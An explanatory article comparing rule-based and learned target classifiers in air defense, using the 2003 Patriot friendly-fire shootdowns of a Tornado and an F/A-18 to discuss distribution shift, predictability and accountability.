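# Rule-based and learned target classification in air defense when conditions change

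## How an air-defense system labels what it tracks

An air-defense system combines radars, computers, missile launchers and human crews to protect an area against aircraft and missiles. Much of its work is labelling, because the crew or the computer has to work out whether an object on the radar is an airliner, a fighter, a ballistic missile or a flock of birds, and whose it is, before anyone can sensibly fire at it. Computers do most of this because there is so little time. Engineers have two broad ways to build the software. They can write the decision conditions themselves, which gives a rule-based classifier, or fit a decision boundary to examples with known answers, which gives a learned classifier, now usually a neural network.

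Rule-based and learned classifiers both make mistakes that can kill people. In 2003, the US Army's Patriot system, which ran on written criteria, shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. People disagree about which kind of classifier fails more acceptably when conditions differ from the ones its makers planned for. To follow that dispute, readers need to know what happens between a radar detection and a missile launch.

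### From contact to engagement

A radar detects an object when the object's echo stands out from the background noise. At that point the crew has a contact, which means they know only that something is there. The computer uses further echoes from the same object to build a track, a record of its position, speed, heading and altitude over time.

The track then needs two labels. Classification gives the kind of object, and identification gives whether it is friendly, hostile or neutral. The U.S. Air Force doctrine manual *Counterair Operations* lists three levels of "combat identification": whether the target is friend, foe or neutral, then its type of platform, then its intent. Knowing the type is often not enough to tell which side an object is on. In the 1991 Gulf War, allied Syrian forces had the same Soviet tanks as the Iraqi enemy, and Iraq had the same French-made aircraft as the French,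 according to *Who Goes There*, a 1993 Office of Technology Assessment report for the US Congress.

Sometimes, though, the label for what a track is also settles whose it is. An anti-radiation missile homes on a radar's emissions, so the radar crew is its target, and once the software classifies an incoming track as one, no one asks whose it is. Evidence about whose a track is can also affect the label for what it is. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) records that Patriot recognized hostile missiles partly by their flight profile and partly by the absence of a friendly radio reply. A failed radio on a friendly aircraft could therefore contribute to the system classifying it as a missile.

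The radio reply is part of IFF (identification friend or foe), in which the ground unit transmits a coded question and a friendly aircraft answers it. A valid answer is good evidence that an object is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, since it may be neutral or a friend whose transponder has failed. *Who Goes There* concludes that such question-and-answer systems only ever identify friends. The rules of engagement, the orders that tell forces when they may fire, therefore determine how to treat an object that doesn't answer. Navy fighters defending an aircraft carrier presume that an approaching unknown is hostile until it proves otherwise, because one attacker getting through could cripple the ship. Fighters defending a wide area with several layers of defense behind them presume the opposite. A radar crew that believes a missile is coming straight at it is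 in a situation much more like the carrier's.

The decision to fire comes after identification. *Patriot Air Defense System*, a chapter in a US Army handbook, describes the sequence for Patriot. The radar sends track data to a computer in the engagement control station, the truck-mounted cabin where the crew works. Each target is labeled unknown, friendly or hostile. If a target is hostile, the computer can send a launch command to a chosen launcher. The radar then picks up the outgoing missile and guides it toward the target.

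How much control a Patriot crew has over an engagement depends on the system's operating mode. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who worked on Army air defense for more than 35 years, describes two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system holds fire until an operator authorizes the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. In both modes, the operator can still abort the missile in flight. Between classification and firing, the crew is also supposed to consider information the radar cannot supply, such as who is meant to be flying where. But Hawley says automatic mode gives operators few points at which to influence the engagement logic. The Tornado case shows how little a crew may be able to contribute, since the operators saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile and had about a minute to respond.

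Automatic mode exists because, as Hawley accepts, ballistic missile engagements are too complex and too fast for a person to handle step by step. In *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)*, Jones, Kress and colleagues (2020) simulated the chain from finding a target to assessing the result. They left decisions to people in the low-stress scenario, gave people AI assistance under moderate stress, and fully automated decisions under high stress. The outcome depends more on the classifier's initial output when there is less time.

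An air-defense system can classify a friendly or harmless object as a threat (a false positive) or a real threat as friendly or harmless (a false negative). Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. *Who Goes There* illustrates the consequence with a curve. As measures against friendly fire grow stricter, losses to friendly fire fall while losses to the enemy rise, so total losses are lowest at some intermediate level of strictness. The curve is schematic and not based on data, but the reasoning behind it is hard to dispute.

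### A rule and a score for the same track

A classifier can use the radar's own track data, IFF replies, radio and radar emissions from the target, infrared or visible-light images, or finer radar signatures such as range profiles, which show how strongly each slice of a target along the line of sight reflects. Much of the research on learned classifiers uses synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which combines echoes from a moving platform into an image of the ground. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers about 260 contributions on that sensor alone.

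Track data are enough to show how the two kinds of classifier differ. Patriot's software, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-education site, analyzes speed, range, altitude and angle of descent, among other things. Here is a much smaller rule, with thresholds invented for illustration. Label a track "anti-radiation missile" if all of these hold:

- its speed is above 250 meters per second;
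- its heading is within 10° of the line to the radar;
- it is descending at more than 5°;
- it has given no valid IFF reply.

Anyone can read this rule and work out by hand how it would classify any track. Its thresholds are hard, so a track descending at 4.9° cannot qualify, whatever its other features, even though one at 5.1° can. Hawley calls automation "brittle" when it cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations, and hard thresholds might be one source of that problem.

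A learned classifier can take the same four inputs and turn them into a score between 0 and 1. In the simplest version, logistic regression, it multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into that range:

z = −6 + 1.0·s − 1.5·h + 2.0·d − 4.0·f

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here s is speed in hundreds of meters per second, h is the angle between the heading and the line to the radar in tens of degrees, d is the descent angle in tens of degrees, and f is 1 if the track gave a valid IFF reply and 0 if it did not. These weights are invented too. In a real system, engineers would collect past or simulated tracks, mark each one 1 for a missile or 0 for anything else, and use an algorithm to find the weights that make the scores match the marks as closely as possible.

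The algorithm sets the weights through repeated small corrections. Suppose that partway through training it gives a score of 0.7 to a friendly jet flying at 260 meters per second. The correct score is 0, so the error is 0.7. The algorithm lowers each weight by the error times the corresponding input times a small step size. With a step size of 0.1 and speed entered in hundreds of meters per second, the weight on speed drops by 0.1 × 0.7 × 2.6, or about 0.18. After many passes through the examples, the corrections roughly cancel out and the weights settle.

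Three invented tracks show the rule and the finished score coming apart:

| Track | Speed | Angle off radar line | Descent | IFF reply | Rule | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-radiation missile | 700 m/s | 2° | 30° | none | missile | 0.999 |
| Friendly jet, failed transponder | 260 m/s | 4° | 6° | none | missile | 0.06 |
| Friendly jet in a steep dive | 450 m/s | 2° | 30° | valid | not a missile | 0.55 |

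If the engineers treat anything above 0.5 as a missile, each classifier produces one false positive, on a different aircraft. The rule catches the jet with the failed transponder because that jet just clears every threshold. The score catches the diving jet even though it answered the IFF question, because in a weighted sum enough speed and descent can outweigh the reply. In the rule, a valid reply is a veto. (None of this favors either method. Other thresholds or other weights would have reversed both results.)

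People still choose the inputs, the training examples and the cut-off. A higher cut-off causes fewer false alarms but more missed missiles. Raising it to 0.6 clears the diving jet, but also clears any real missile that scores 0.58. A score of 0.55 means a 55 percent chance of a missile only if the scores are calibrated, and fitting the weights does not guarantee that. A neural network replaces the single weighted sum with many layers of weighted sums. This lets the boundary bend around complicated patterns, but an engineer can no longer tell from any single weight how much speed matters.

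### When conditions change

The weights came from examples, so they carry the conditions in which somebody collected those examples. Write x for the measurements on a track, y for its true class, and p(x, y) for how often each combination of the two occurs. Distribution shift means that

p_train(x, y) ≠ p_use(x, y).

The joint distribution p(x, y) can be factored as p(y | x)·p(x) or as p(x | y)·p(y). *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper about educational software, classifies distribution shifts by which of these factors changes.

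Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while the probability of each label given an input, p(y | x), stays the same. For example, weeks of low cloud might push all traffic, friendly and hostile alike, down to altitudes that the training flights seldom covered. A track with the same measurements is as likely to be hostile as before, but most tracks now resemble few of the classifier's training examples. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes an everyday case, a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night.

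In label shift, the class proportions p(y) change, but the distribution of features within each class, p(x | y), stays the same. For example, missiles and aircraft may look just as they did in training, but half the training set was missiles, while nearly every track over the battlefield is an aircraft.

New classes pose a different problem because the classifier has no correct label for them. If a new type of attack drone appears, a classifier that can only output "aircraft" or "missile" will call it one or the other. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls this semantic shift and defines new classes as those in the test set that were absent from training. Semantic shift can easily occur together with a change in class proportions. For example, a war that brings new drones will probably also bring more friendly aircraft. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift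 Data* (2025) studies this combination.

Another kind of shift is concept drift, in which p(y | x) itself changes, so the same measurements come to mean something else. If transponders start failing more often, a fast, descending, silent track is more likely to be a friend than it used to be. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* describes concept drift as perhaps the hardest shift to adapt to, since p(y | x) is what a supervised model tries to estimate. Real changes also rarely fit one category. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of object detectors moved from one setting to another, treats the causes of shift as interacting.

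Written rules can go out of date in all the same ways as a training set. An engineer who sets a descent threshold at 5° relies on assumptions about how missiles and friendly aircraft fly, and those assumptions serve the same purpose as training data. Unlike a training set, which is a file somebody can inspect and count, the assumptions may be recorded only in the threshold.

### Four properties of a classifier

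When people call a classifier reliable, they may mean that they can predict its behavior before use, that its failures are limited in severity, that they can explain a failure afterwards, or that it is accurate. A classifier with one of these properties may lack the others.

The four-line rule is predictable in the sense that anyone can compute its output for any track in advance. The score is predictable in the same sense, because its formula is fixed and the same inputs always give the same number. But someone reading the rule can also quickly see how it will treat whole groups of tracks, which nobody can do with a large neural network. Engineers still can't use either the rule or the formula to predict which tracks will appear, so a track they didn't foresee may meet all four conditions and surprise them.

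"Bounded" can refer to a limit on what a classifier can do or on how often it errs. In the first sense, the rule is bounded because it can never label a track with a valid IFF reply as a missile, in any weather and against any enemy, while the score can, as the diving jet showed. For the second sense, *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) sets out to bound a model's error in use from its error under training conditions and a measure of how far the conditions have shifted. Such a bound can be valid but too loose to show that the classifier is accurate, as a proven ceiling of 40 percent errors would be. It also depends on knowing something about the shift. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) states that meaningful prediction of the labels in new data is not feasible without some assumption about the kind of shift.

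Explaining a failure means tracing a particular wrong label to its cause, which investigators can do only after the shot. For the jet with the failed transponder, this is easy with the rule, because all four conditions held and one of them held only because the transponder was broken. The four-weight score is nearly as easy to explain, since an investigator can list what each input added to the total. With millions of weights, an investigator can still list every calculation, but the list no longer explains why the system chose the label.

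Accuracy is the share of labels that are correct, and it depends on the mix of tracks being labelled. Zhou and colleagues therefore list accuracy, generalization to unseen conditions and robustness to disturbance as separate requirements for radar recognition. Accuracy is also hard to measure in the field because tracks come without true labels. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) found that estimates based on a detector's confidence understate its error rate when conditions differ from those in training. The paper's improved method compares the mix of outputs in use with the mix of labels in training. It did better on measured radar data but can still miss errors that leave the overall proportions unchanged, such as equal numbers of missiles labelled as aircraft and aircraft labelled as missiles.

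A single accuracy figure may also not show which kind of error a classifier makes. A rule that labels every track friendly would miss every missile, yet where threats are rare it would be right almost all the time. It would also be perfectly predictable, its failures would be easy to explain, and it would never cause a friendly aircraft to be shot down.

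## How Patriot's rules misclassified friendly aircraft in 2003

Patriot crews had no orders to shoot at aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. Their mission was to stop ballistic missiles, and they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. But they shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen, and both times they believed they were firing at a missile.

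A mistake like that can have several causes. The written criteria may be bad, or they may be sound but applied to a false measurement. The crew may also fire on a label that deserved another look. A learned classifier directly replaces only the written criteria, so it doesn't repair a transponder or give the crew more time.

### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on March 23, 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. Some accounts give the date as March 22 because it was still that day in London. The aircraft had just begun to descend and was at 17,938 feet when a Patriot missile hit it, killing both crewmen. The RAF's board of inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses. The Ministry of Defence published a summary of its findings in May 2004.

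The Patriot crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the system picked up the Tornado and displayed it as an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. The battery sent an IFF query and got no response. The track now met every criterion for an anti-radiation missile, and the crew fired in self-defense.

The board thought the criteria were partly to blame. They were very broad because they covered the many kinds of anti-radiation missile available worldwide, and a Tornado starting its descent toward the base met them. The board wanted much tighter criteria, based on the known threat from Iraq.

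The software applied its criteria as written, but they were too loose for this war. With tighter criteria, Patriot might have failed to recognize an Iraqi missile that intelligence had missed. The published summary doesn't address that risk. It also omits the thresholds, so outsiders can't check how narrowly the Tornado met them or how much tighter they would have had to be to exclude it.

The problems behind the missing IFF reply began before the engagement. IFF had an unencrypted mode, Mode 1, which coalition aircraft in Iraq used, and an encrypted one, Mode 4. The battery's Mode 4 equipment worked throughout the engagement, but the battery had no Mode 1 codes loaded. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighboring battery. The board suspected that this had made the codes harder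 to get.

Ground staff tested the Tornado's Mode 4 transponder before engine start and found it working, and the navigator checked the switches at the right times during the flight. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft responded to any query during the mission, and it concluded that the transponder had a fault. The most likely cause was a power failure, and some power failures produced no warning in the cockpit. A crew could follow the procedure for flying home without IFF only if they knew that their IFF had failed.

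According to the board, a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the engagement. The board also held that the absence of Mode 1 codes made the accident more likely, but the codes would not have helped if the power failure had disabled the whole transponder, because the aircraft could not have answered a Mode 1 query either.

Strictly speaking, the computer's inputs were all correct. The aircraft was descending toward the battery and had not replied. The weakness was in the criteria, which classified a track fitting that description as a missile and counted the missing reply as evidence.

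A single fault took away the Tornado's protection and also helped make it look like a missile, so the failures behind the accident were not all independent, as they are often described. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) counts three separate and independent failures: automated target identification, IFF, and the human who approved the shot. That account would make the accident look like a rare coincidence. Scharre also says the misidentification may not have been preventable, which is hard to reconcile with the board's complaint about the criteria. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of software in military accidents, cites a later book by Scharre as reporting that operational testing had already revealed the risk of Patriot mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. The Army had neither corrected the problem nor included it in operator training.

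Scharre reports that the battery was in semi-automatic mode, so somebody had to accept the label before the battery fired, with about a minute to decide. The label described the last few moments of flight. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the system would probably have reclassified it. Waiting also carried a risk, because if the label had been right, a missile would have been getting closer.

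The crew had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had practiced against generic threats more than against Iraqi ones or false alarms. They also lacked context that might have made them doubt the anti-radiation missile symbol. No Iraqi aircraft flew during the war, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*. Anti-radiation missiles are usually launched from aircraft, so anyone with a full picture of the airspace had some reason to be suspicious of one. This battery didn't have that picture because it was cut off from headquarters, which the board called "autonomous" operation. The board thought that a better view of the wider situation would probably have helped the crew recognize a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

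The crew broke no rules, but the board criticized the rules of engagement for allowing a crew to shoot down a friendly aircraft in self-defense once the system had misclassified it. The board listed eight contributory factors, including misleading British instructions on flying without IFF.

US Central Command, which ran the war, reached a narrower conclusion. The American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports its finding that a failed transponder led Patriot to misidentify the aircraft, and that the crew had followed existing procedures without negligence. This is compatible with the British findings, but Central Command did not cite Patriot's classification criteria, which the British board also blamed.

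### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders told Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby. According to Hawley, a battery in automatic mode could engage a track only if a launcher was ready, so standby let commanders check a track again before firing without taking the system out of automatic mode. Everyone had to remember that the launcher's status was now what prevented an accidental engagement.

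On April 2, two Navy F/A-18s were passing near Karbala, in central Iraq, on their way back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. In Hawley's account, Patriot reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at the battalion command post, wanting only to prepare for an engagement, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so this amounted to an order to fire. Hawley thinks the director either didn't know this or forgot it under pressure.

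Two interceptors killed Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of one of the jets. They were newer PAC-3s, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), whereas an older PAC-2 had hit the Tornado. A PAC-3 uses its own radar seeker as it nears the target and destroys it by hitting it directly. According to Hawley, the seeker looked for the ballistic missile, found nothing there, and found the F/A-18 instead.

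If Hawley is right, the classification rule was probably sound, since a track with the speed, altitude and descent of a ballistic missile should be classified as one. The track was already false when the system applied the rule. A learned classifier would have started from the same false track, and whether it did any better might have depended on whether its training examples included such tracks.

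How can interference look like a missile? Postol, in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, a set of slides from 2004 by an MIT physicist, proposes a mechanism. A radar measures distance by timing an echo. If a pulse takes a time t to go out and come back at the speed of light c, the object is at a distance

R = c·t / 2.

Now suppose that two similar Patriot radars are watching the same aircraft. One of them receives its own echo and then, slightly later, an echo of the other radar's pulse. It can treat the late arrival as an echo of its own pulse from something farther away. With a delay of 0.1 milliseconds, the example in the slides, the extra distance is

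300,000 km/s × 0.0001 s / 2 = 15 km.

The radar would then place a second object 15 kilometers beyond the aircraft along the same line of sight. This "ghost" moves with the aircraft and appears higher because the radar is looking upward. Postol calculates that for some combinations of aircraft altitude and distance between the radars, the ghost's apparent altitude, speed and rate of descent closely match those of a short-range ballistic missile. An ordinary jet flying at 0.85 times the speed of sound could produce such a ghost.

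Postol worked from estimated battery positions and called the result a guess, so it shows only that this could happen. Other evidence suggests that something similar did happen. Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War* describes a history in which the Army command in charge of the Patriots blamed the mass of electronic equipment on the battlefield for confusing radars and communications. The command thought this could have contributed to the loss of the American jet and recommended further analysis. An article in the AI Incident Database quotes a reporter who was in a Patriot command post and describes crews seeing spurious ballistic missiles. Some corresponded to nothing, while others were friendly aircraft. At one point a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, ran in shouting at the crew not to shoot.

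John Pike, a defense analyst, told MIT Technology Review that the Army had never planned to operate so many batteries so close to one another and to other radars. If so, this was a clear case of distribution shift, because the radar environment had changed even though the missiles and aircraft may have behaved as the engineers expected.

Central Command gave a different account in a summary of its own investigation, released more than 20 months after the incident and described in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). According to the summary, a Patriot battery mistook the F/A-18 itself for an Iraqi missile and alerted a command center, which designated the jet's flight path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery closer to the front also detected the plane, mistook it for a missile, and concluded that the missile was heading for its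 own position. Operators at all three places became more confident because their reports agreed. The summary did not explain how a plane could be mistaken for a much faster missile.

The classification criteria were badly wrong if the radars measured the jet correctly and the software still called it a ballistic missile, but they may have been fine if interference corrupted the measurements. Postol's mechanism could reconcile the two accounts, since the jet's own reflections would have created the false track, and operators could then have connected that track with the real aircraft. In that case, the agreement between the batteries would be much weaker evidence than it seemed, because both would have been reacting to the same aircraft. No public investigation has confirmed this mechanism.

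It is also unclear why the interceptors hit the jet. Hawley attributes the hit to bad luck. Postol told MIT Technology Review that a launched missile should search only a limited area, and that interceptors in two cases had turned well away from the trajectories of their supposed targets. He concluded that something was wrong with the homing. Scharre still considered the question open 13 years after the event.

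The human error was the command center's order to the battery. NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, an unofficial copy of a news report, quotes Central Command's summary as stating that the center ordered the battery to "launch status" and violated proper procedures in doing so. Hawley's account of the order fits this wording better than it fits the Post's paraphrase, in which the center ordered the launch of two missiles. The battery had been on standby so that a person could catch a bad track, and the order removed that safeguard.

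There is more disagreement about what the director should have done next. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the engagement after launch, because it believed there was enough evidence to do so. Hawley thought this was hindsight, and that the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army trained them to do. The time available supports Hawley. White's father said Navy officials had told the family that the missiles destroyed the jet less than ten seconds after White saw them launch. Central Command eventually decided against disciplining anyone. According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*, the Army Research Laboratory team that studied the shootdowns traced the crews' apparent shortcomings to decisions that developers, testers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier.

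### The F-16 that fired on a Patriot battery

On March 24, between the two shootdowns, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, at the battery. It knocked out the radar but hurt no one.

The Los Angeles Times described the battery as preparing to fire. The Defense Science Board's account mentions only the pilot's error in mistaking the battery for an enemy missile site. A radar can lock on to an aircraft without the software having classified it as a threat, so the incident is weak evidence that Patriot misclassified another aircraft. It does show that pilots had come to expect Patriot radars to lock on to them. Ding notes that this happened so often that pilots feared flying where Patriots were operating, and that ghost tracks played no part in this incident or the loss of the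 Tornado.

### How far investigators could trace the failures

From August 2003 to June 2004, the Defense Science Board's task force studied all three incidents. It described complex chains of events and wrote that there was "often insufficient data to pin down the exact causes of failure." Its main criticisms were therefore general. Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Batteries were often nearly alone on the battlefield, with weak links to other air-defense systems. Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for a war with some 4,000 friendly flights for every missile engagement.

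The public summary doesn't match these problems to individual incidents. The criticism of Mode 4 fits the Tornado case much better than the F/A-18 case, where the trouble apparently began with a false track. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army document warning that exercises in the region had positively identified too few aircraft and that there were "too many points of failure", but this warning is also too general to show which points failed in a particular incident.

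Investigators of the Tornado shootdown could compare the aircraft's flight profile with Patriot's written criteria and see that it met them. They could also establish that one IFF reply would have changed the outcome. People usually cite this ability to trace a decision as the advantage of rules. The investigators couldn't determine for certain why the transponder was silent, but that question was separate from how Patriot classified targets.

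Being able to read the classification criteria helped investigators much less with the F/A-18. They established what the director had ordered and why the launchers fired, but the origin of the missile track and the interceptors' path to the jet remained in dispute. Those questions concern radar signals and a missile's seeker, so reading the classification rules can't resolve them. The Defense Science Board's full report might resolve some of them, but it is classified, so people outside the government can't tell how much investigators never learned and how much they couldn't publish.

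## Three views of rules and learned classifiers

People draw three different conclusions from the 2003 shootdowns about how to build the next air-defense classifier. Some conclude that software which can kill should run on explicit rules, because investigators could at least read Patriot's rules and object to them. Others point out that those rules were bad even though they were readable, and would prefer a learned classifier with a measured error rate. Still others think both groups are focusing on the wrong component, because crews with better training, working IFF and less freedom to fire might have spared the aircraft with either kind of classifier.

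Few of the people discussed below hold any one of these views without qualification, and some of the best-known arguments for rules come from people who stop short of recommending their use.

### The case for rules that people can read

People can object to a written rule before anyone uses it to make a lethal decision. A commander or a lawyer can read "descending at more than 5°" and ask what happens to friendly jets coming in to land. Reading a list of a learned classifier's ten million weights would not lead them to that question.

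Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, told Congress in 2026 that Patriot and the Navy's Aegis system run on simple if-then code, so engineers can in principle specify the output for every input and trace the reason for it. ARI concedes that such systems have had tragic accidents, but it thinks people could follow the logic afterwards. A neural network learns its decision rules from data, and ARI expects its accuracy to drop unpredictably and without warning once conditions no longer resemble the training data. For example, ARI says a model trained on overhead images of Houston would do badly over Russia or Germany.

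ARI also contrasts neural networks with "deterministic" software, but this argument is weak because a trained network with fixed weights is deterministic too. The real advantage of a short rule is that people can reason about it without running it.

Explicit conditions make a rule easier to test. The invented rule for anti-radiation missiles has four, on speed, heading, descent and IFF reply. A track either meets each condition or doesn't, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and a tester can check them all in an afternoon. A radar image of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 brightness levels can take 256^10,000 different values, a number about 24,000 digits long. Part of that gap comes from the inputs, and a network that used only four track measurements would be much easier to test. Passing all 16 tests would show only that the software applies the rule correctly, and the 5° threshold might still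 be a poor choice.

The effects of a repair are also easier to predict in a rule-based classifier. If engineers raise the descent threshold from 5° to 8°, only tracks descending at angles between those two values can change label. Retraining a network to correct the same mistake might change the label on any track.

Much of the vocabulary for this debate comes from *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study by Arthur Holland Michel, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). According to *Mystery Machines* (2020), UNIDIR's press release for the study, people kept demanding "predictable" and "understandable" military AI without being clear about what either word meant. Predictability is how well people can anticipate what a system will do and what effects it will have. Understandability is how well a given person can grasp how and why the system does what it does.

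Predicting a classifier's labels and understanding how it produces them are separate abilities. A crew that has watched the same network label traffic over the same stretch of sea for years may predict its labels well without knowing how it works. An engineer may understand every line of Patriot's classification criteria but not foresee that a Tornado returning to base will meet them.

*UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) adds that neither quality is static or universally measurable, because both depend on what users can understand and on the environment in which they use the system. If that is right, no laboratory can permanently certify a classifier as predictable. Patriot's criteria, for example, would have been easier to predict in a war with few friendly aircraft.

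Holland Michel's later report on data problems, which UNIDIR (2021) summarizes, reaches the gloomier conclusion that autonomous systems will inevitably fail in ways that are impossible to anticipate. This makes blame hard to assign. It seems unfair to hold a commander responsible for a specific failure that nobody could have foreseen, but the commander did know that some failure would occur.

Spazian and colleagues apply their warnings to autonomous systems in general, so the warnings do not amount to a recommendation of written rules. They do think hidden interactions between components may be more likely in systems that rely on machine learning. They report that people consider code that designers can inspect and change a robust safeguard, but they doubt that anyone knows how well it prevents those interactions in highly autonomous systems.

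The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. Peter Maurer, then its president, told governments that they should rule them out, notably because of their indiscriminate effects. The law of war forbids attacks that don't distinguish military targets from civilians, and a commander who can't anticipate what a weapon will hit can't judge whether it will make that distinction.

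The ICRC's argument counts against both rule-based and learned classifiers. In its position paper, the ICRC (2026) traces the problem to generalized target profiles. The weapon strikes whatever matches the profile, so its user can't know in advance who or what that will be, or exactly when and where. This is true whether an engineer wrote the profile or an algorithm fitted it, and it describes Patriot in automatic mode well. The argument favors rules only to the extent that they make the weapon's effects easier to anticipate. It is also mainly about civilians, so it applies much more directly to a Patriot crew that mistakes an airliner for a missile than to the 2003 shootdowns of military aircraft such as the Tornado.

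Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former Navy fighter pilot, makes the technical case against neural networks. In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (2021), Cummings calls an algorithm brittle when it can't adapt to conditions outside narrow assumptions. Neural networks work from the bottom up, from patterns in the data to a label. People also work from the top down, using context to reject labels that make no sense. A crew that knows the enemy's aircraft are grounded can doubt the label "anti-radiation missile", but a network given only the radar return lacks the context to check it.

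Cummings describes neural networks as brittle, but a rule that leaves out the enemy's air force has the same weakness. Hawley, the Army psychologist, also used "brittle" to describe Patriot's written engagement logic. Cummings therefore gives a good reason to keep people involved in uncertain decisions, but a weaker reason to prefer rules over networks.

### The case for measured error rates

Engineers can write a rule only if they can put the difference between two classes into words, and with radar signatures they often can't. The clearest example is the range profile, a radar signature divided into slices by distance. Two reflecting points at the same distance fall into the same slice, where their echoes reinforce or cancel each other depending on the difference between their path lengths.

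Suppose the points are a distance D apart across the line of sight, and the target turns through a small angle δθ, in radians. The difference between the two round trips changes by 2·D·δθ. A change of half a wavelength, λ/2, is enough to turn reinforcement into cancellation, so the required turn is

δθ = λ / (4D).

For a radar with a wavelength of 3 centimeters and two points 10 meters apart, such as the wingtips of a fighter flying straight at the radar, this comes to 0.03 / 40 = 0.00075 radians, or about 0.04 degrees. An aircraft wobbles by more than that in ordinary flight, so a rule such as "slice 12 must be brighter than slice 9" could flip back and forth even when the target isn't maneuvering. Engineers can use a steadier feature, such as the target's overall length, but this discards most of what the radar measured.

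In *Target Classification Using the Deep Convolutional Networks for SAR Images* (2016), Chen, Wang and colleagues describe the older approach to radar recognition, in which experts designed the features by hand and the choice of features could greatly affect accuracy. They had a neural network learn the features from labelled radar images instead. The network may find combinations of pixels that change little as the target turns, including ones that no expert would have thought to describe.

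People who favor learned classifiers also distrust hand-set thresholds. An engineer who set a descent threshold at 5° rather than 7° presumably had a reason, but nobody can tell from the number whether the reason was good. Checking it requires counting how many friendly jets descend at more than 5°. Developers of a learned classifier do this kind of check routinely. They hold back some of the labelled examples, run the finished classifier on them, and count the false positives and missed threats. They can then move the cut-off and see how both counts change.

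Military developers have a further reason to put accuracy first. When Jones and colleagues simulated air defense under high stress, they let the software make all the decisions. Readable criteria do not help a crew that has only seconds to act, and the crew's survival depends on whether the label is right. The criteria help the people who approve the system beforehand and those who investigate it afterwards.

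ARI wants limits on these weapons but gives a fair account of why the Pentagon wants learned systems. They can sort through far more sensor data than any human team, look for hidden vehicles on the ground as well as missiles and jets in empty air, and keep working when an enemy jams the link to their operators. According to ARI, the Pentagon has decided that delay is the greater danger, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth has called for AI adoption at "wartime speed".

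The argument from complex signatures is convincing for range profiles and radar images, but much less so for the criteria by which Patriot misclassified the Tornado. Those criteria concerned the aircraft's flight profile and its missing IFF reply. They were simple enough to write as a rule, though a learned classifier might still have weighed them better.

Engineers can also test a rule on the same held-back examples and count its errors. The argument from measurement is therefore an argument against trusting a rule because it looks sensible, rather than against using rules at all. If engineers then adjust the rule's thresholds until it makes fewer errors, they are training a classifier simple enough to read, which is close to what the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin recommends for high-stakes decisions.

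An error rate applies to the examples it was measured on. ARI's main complaint about learned targeting is that developers measure accuracy in one environment and commanders use the system in another. Enemies make this worse because they have an incentive to create conditions that the examples didn't cover. ARI worries that they will poison training data or craft inputs that fool a network. Enemies can also exploit rules. For example, an enemy who learns that the threshold is 5° can program a missile to descend at 4.9°.

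### The case for fixing everything around the classifier

An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American anti-missile system of the early 1970s. Safeguard's designers built it to intercept the first missiles of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where almost nothing friendly flies and where they were willing to accept a great deal of risk. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in cluttered airspace full of friendly aircraft. Hawley thinks the Army never fully understood what that difference meant.

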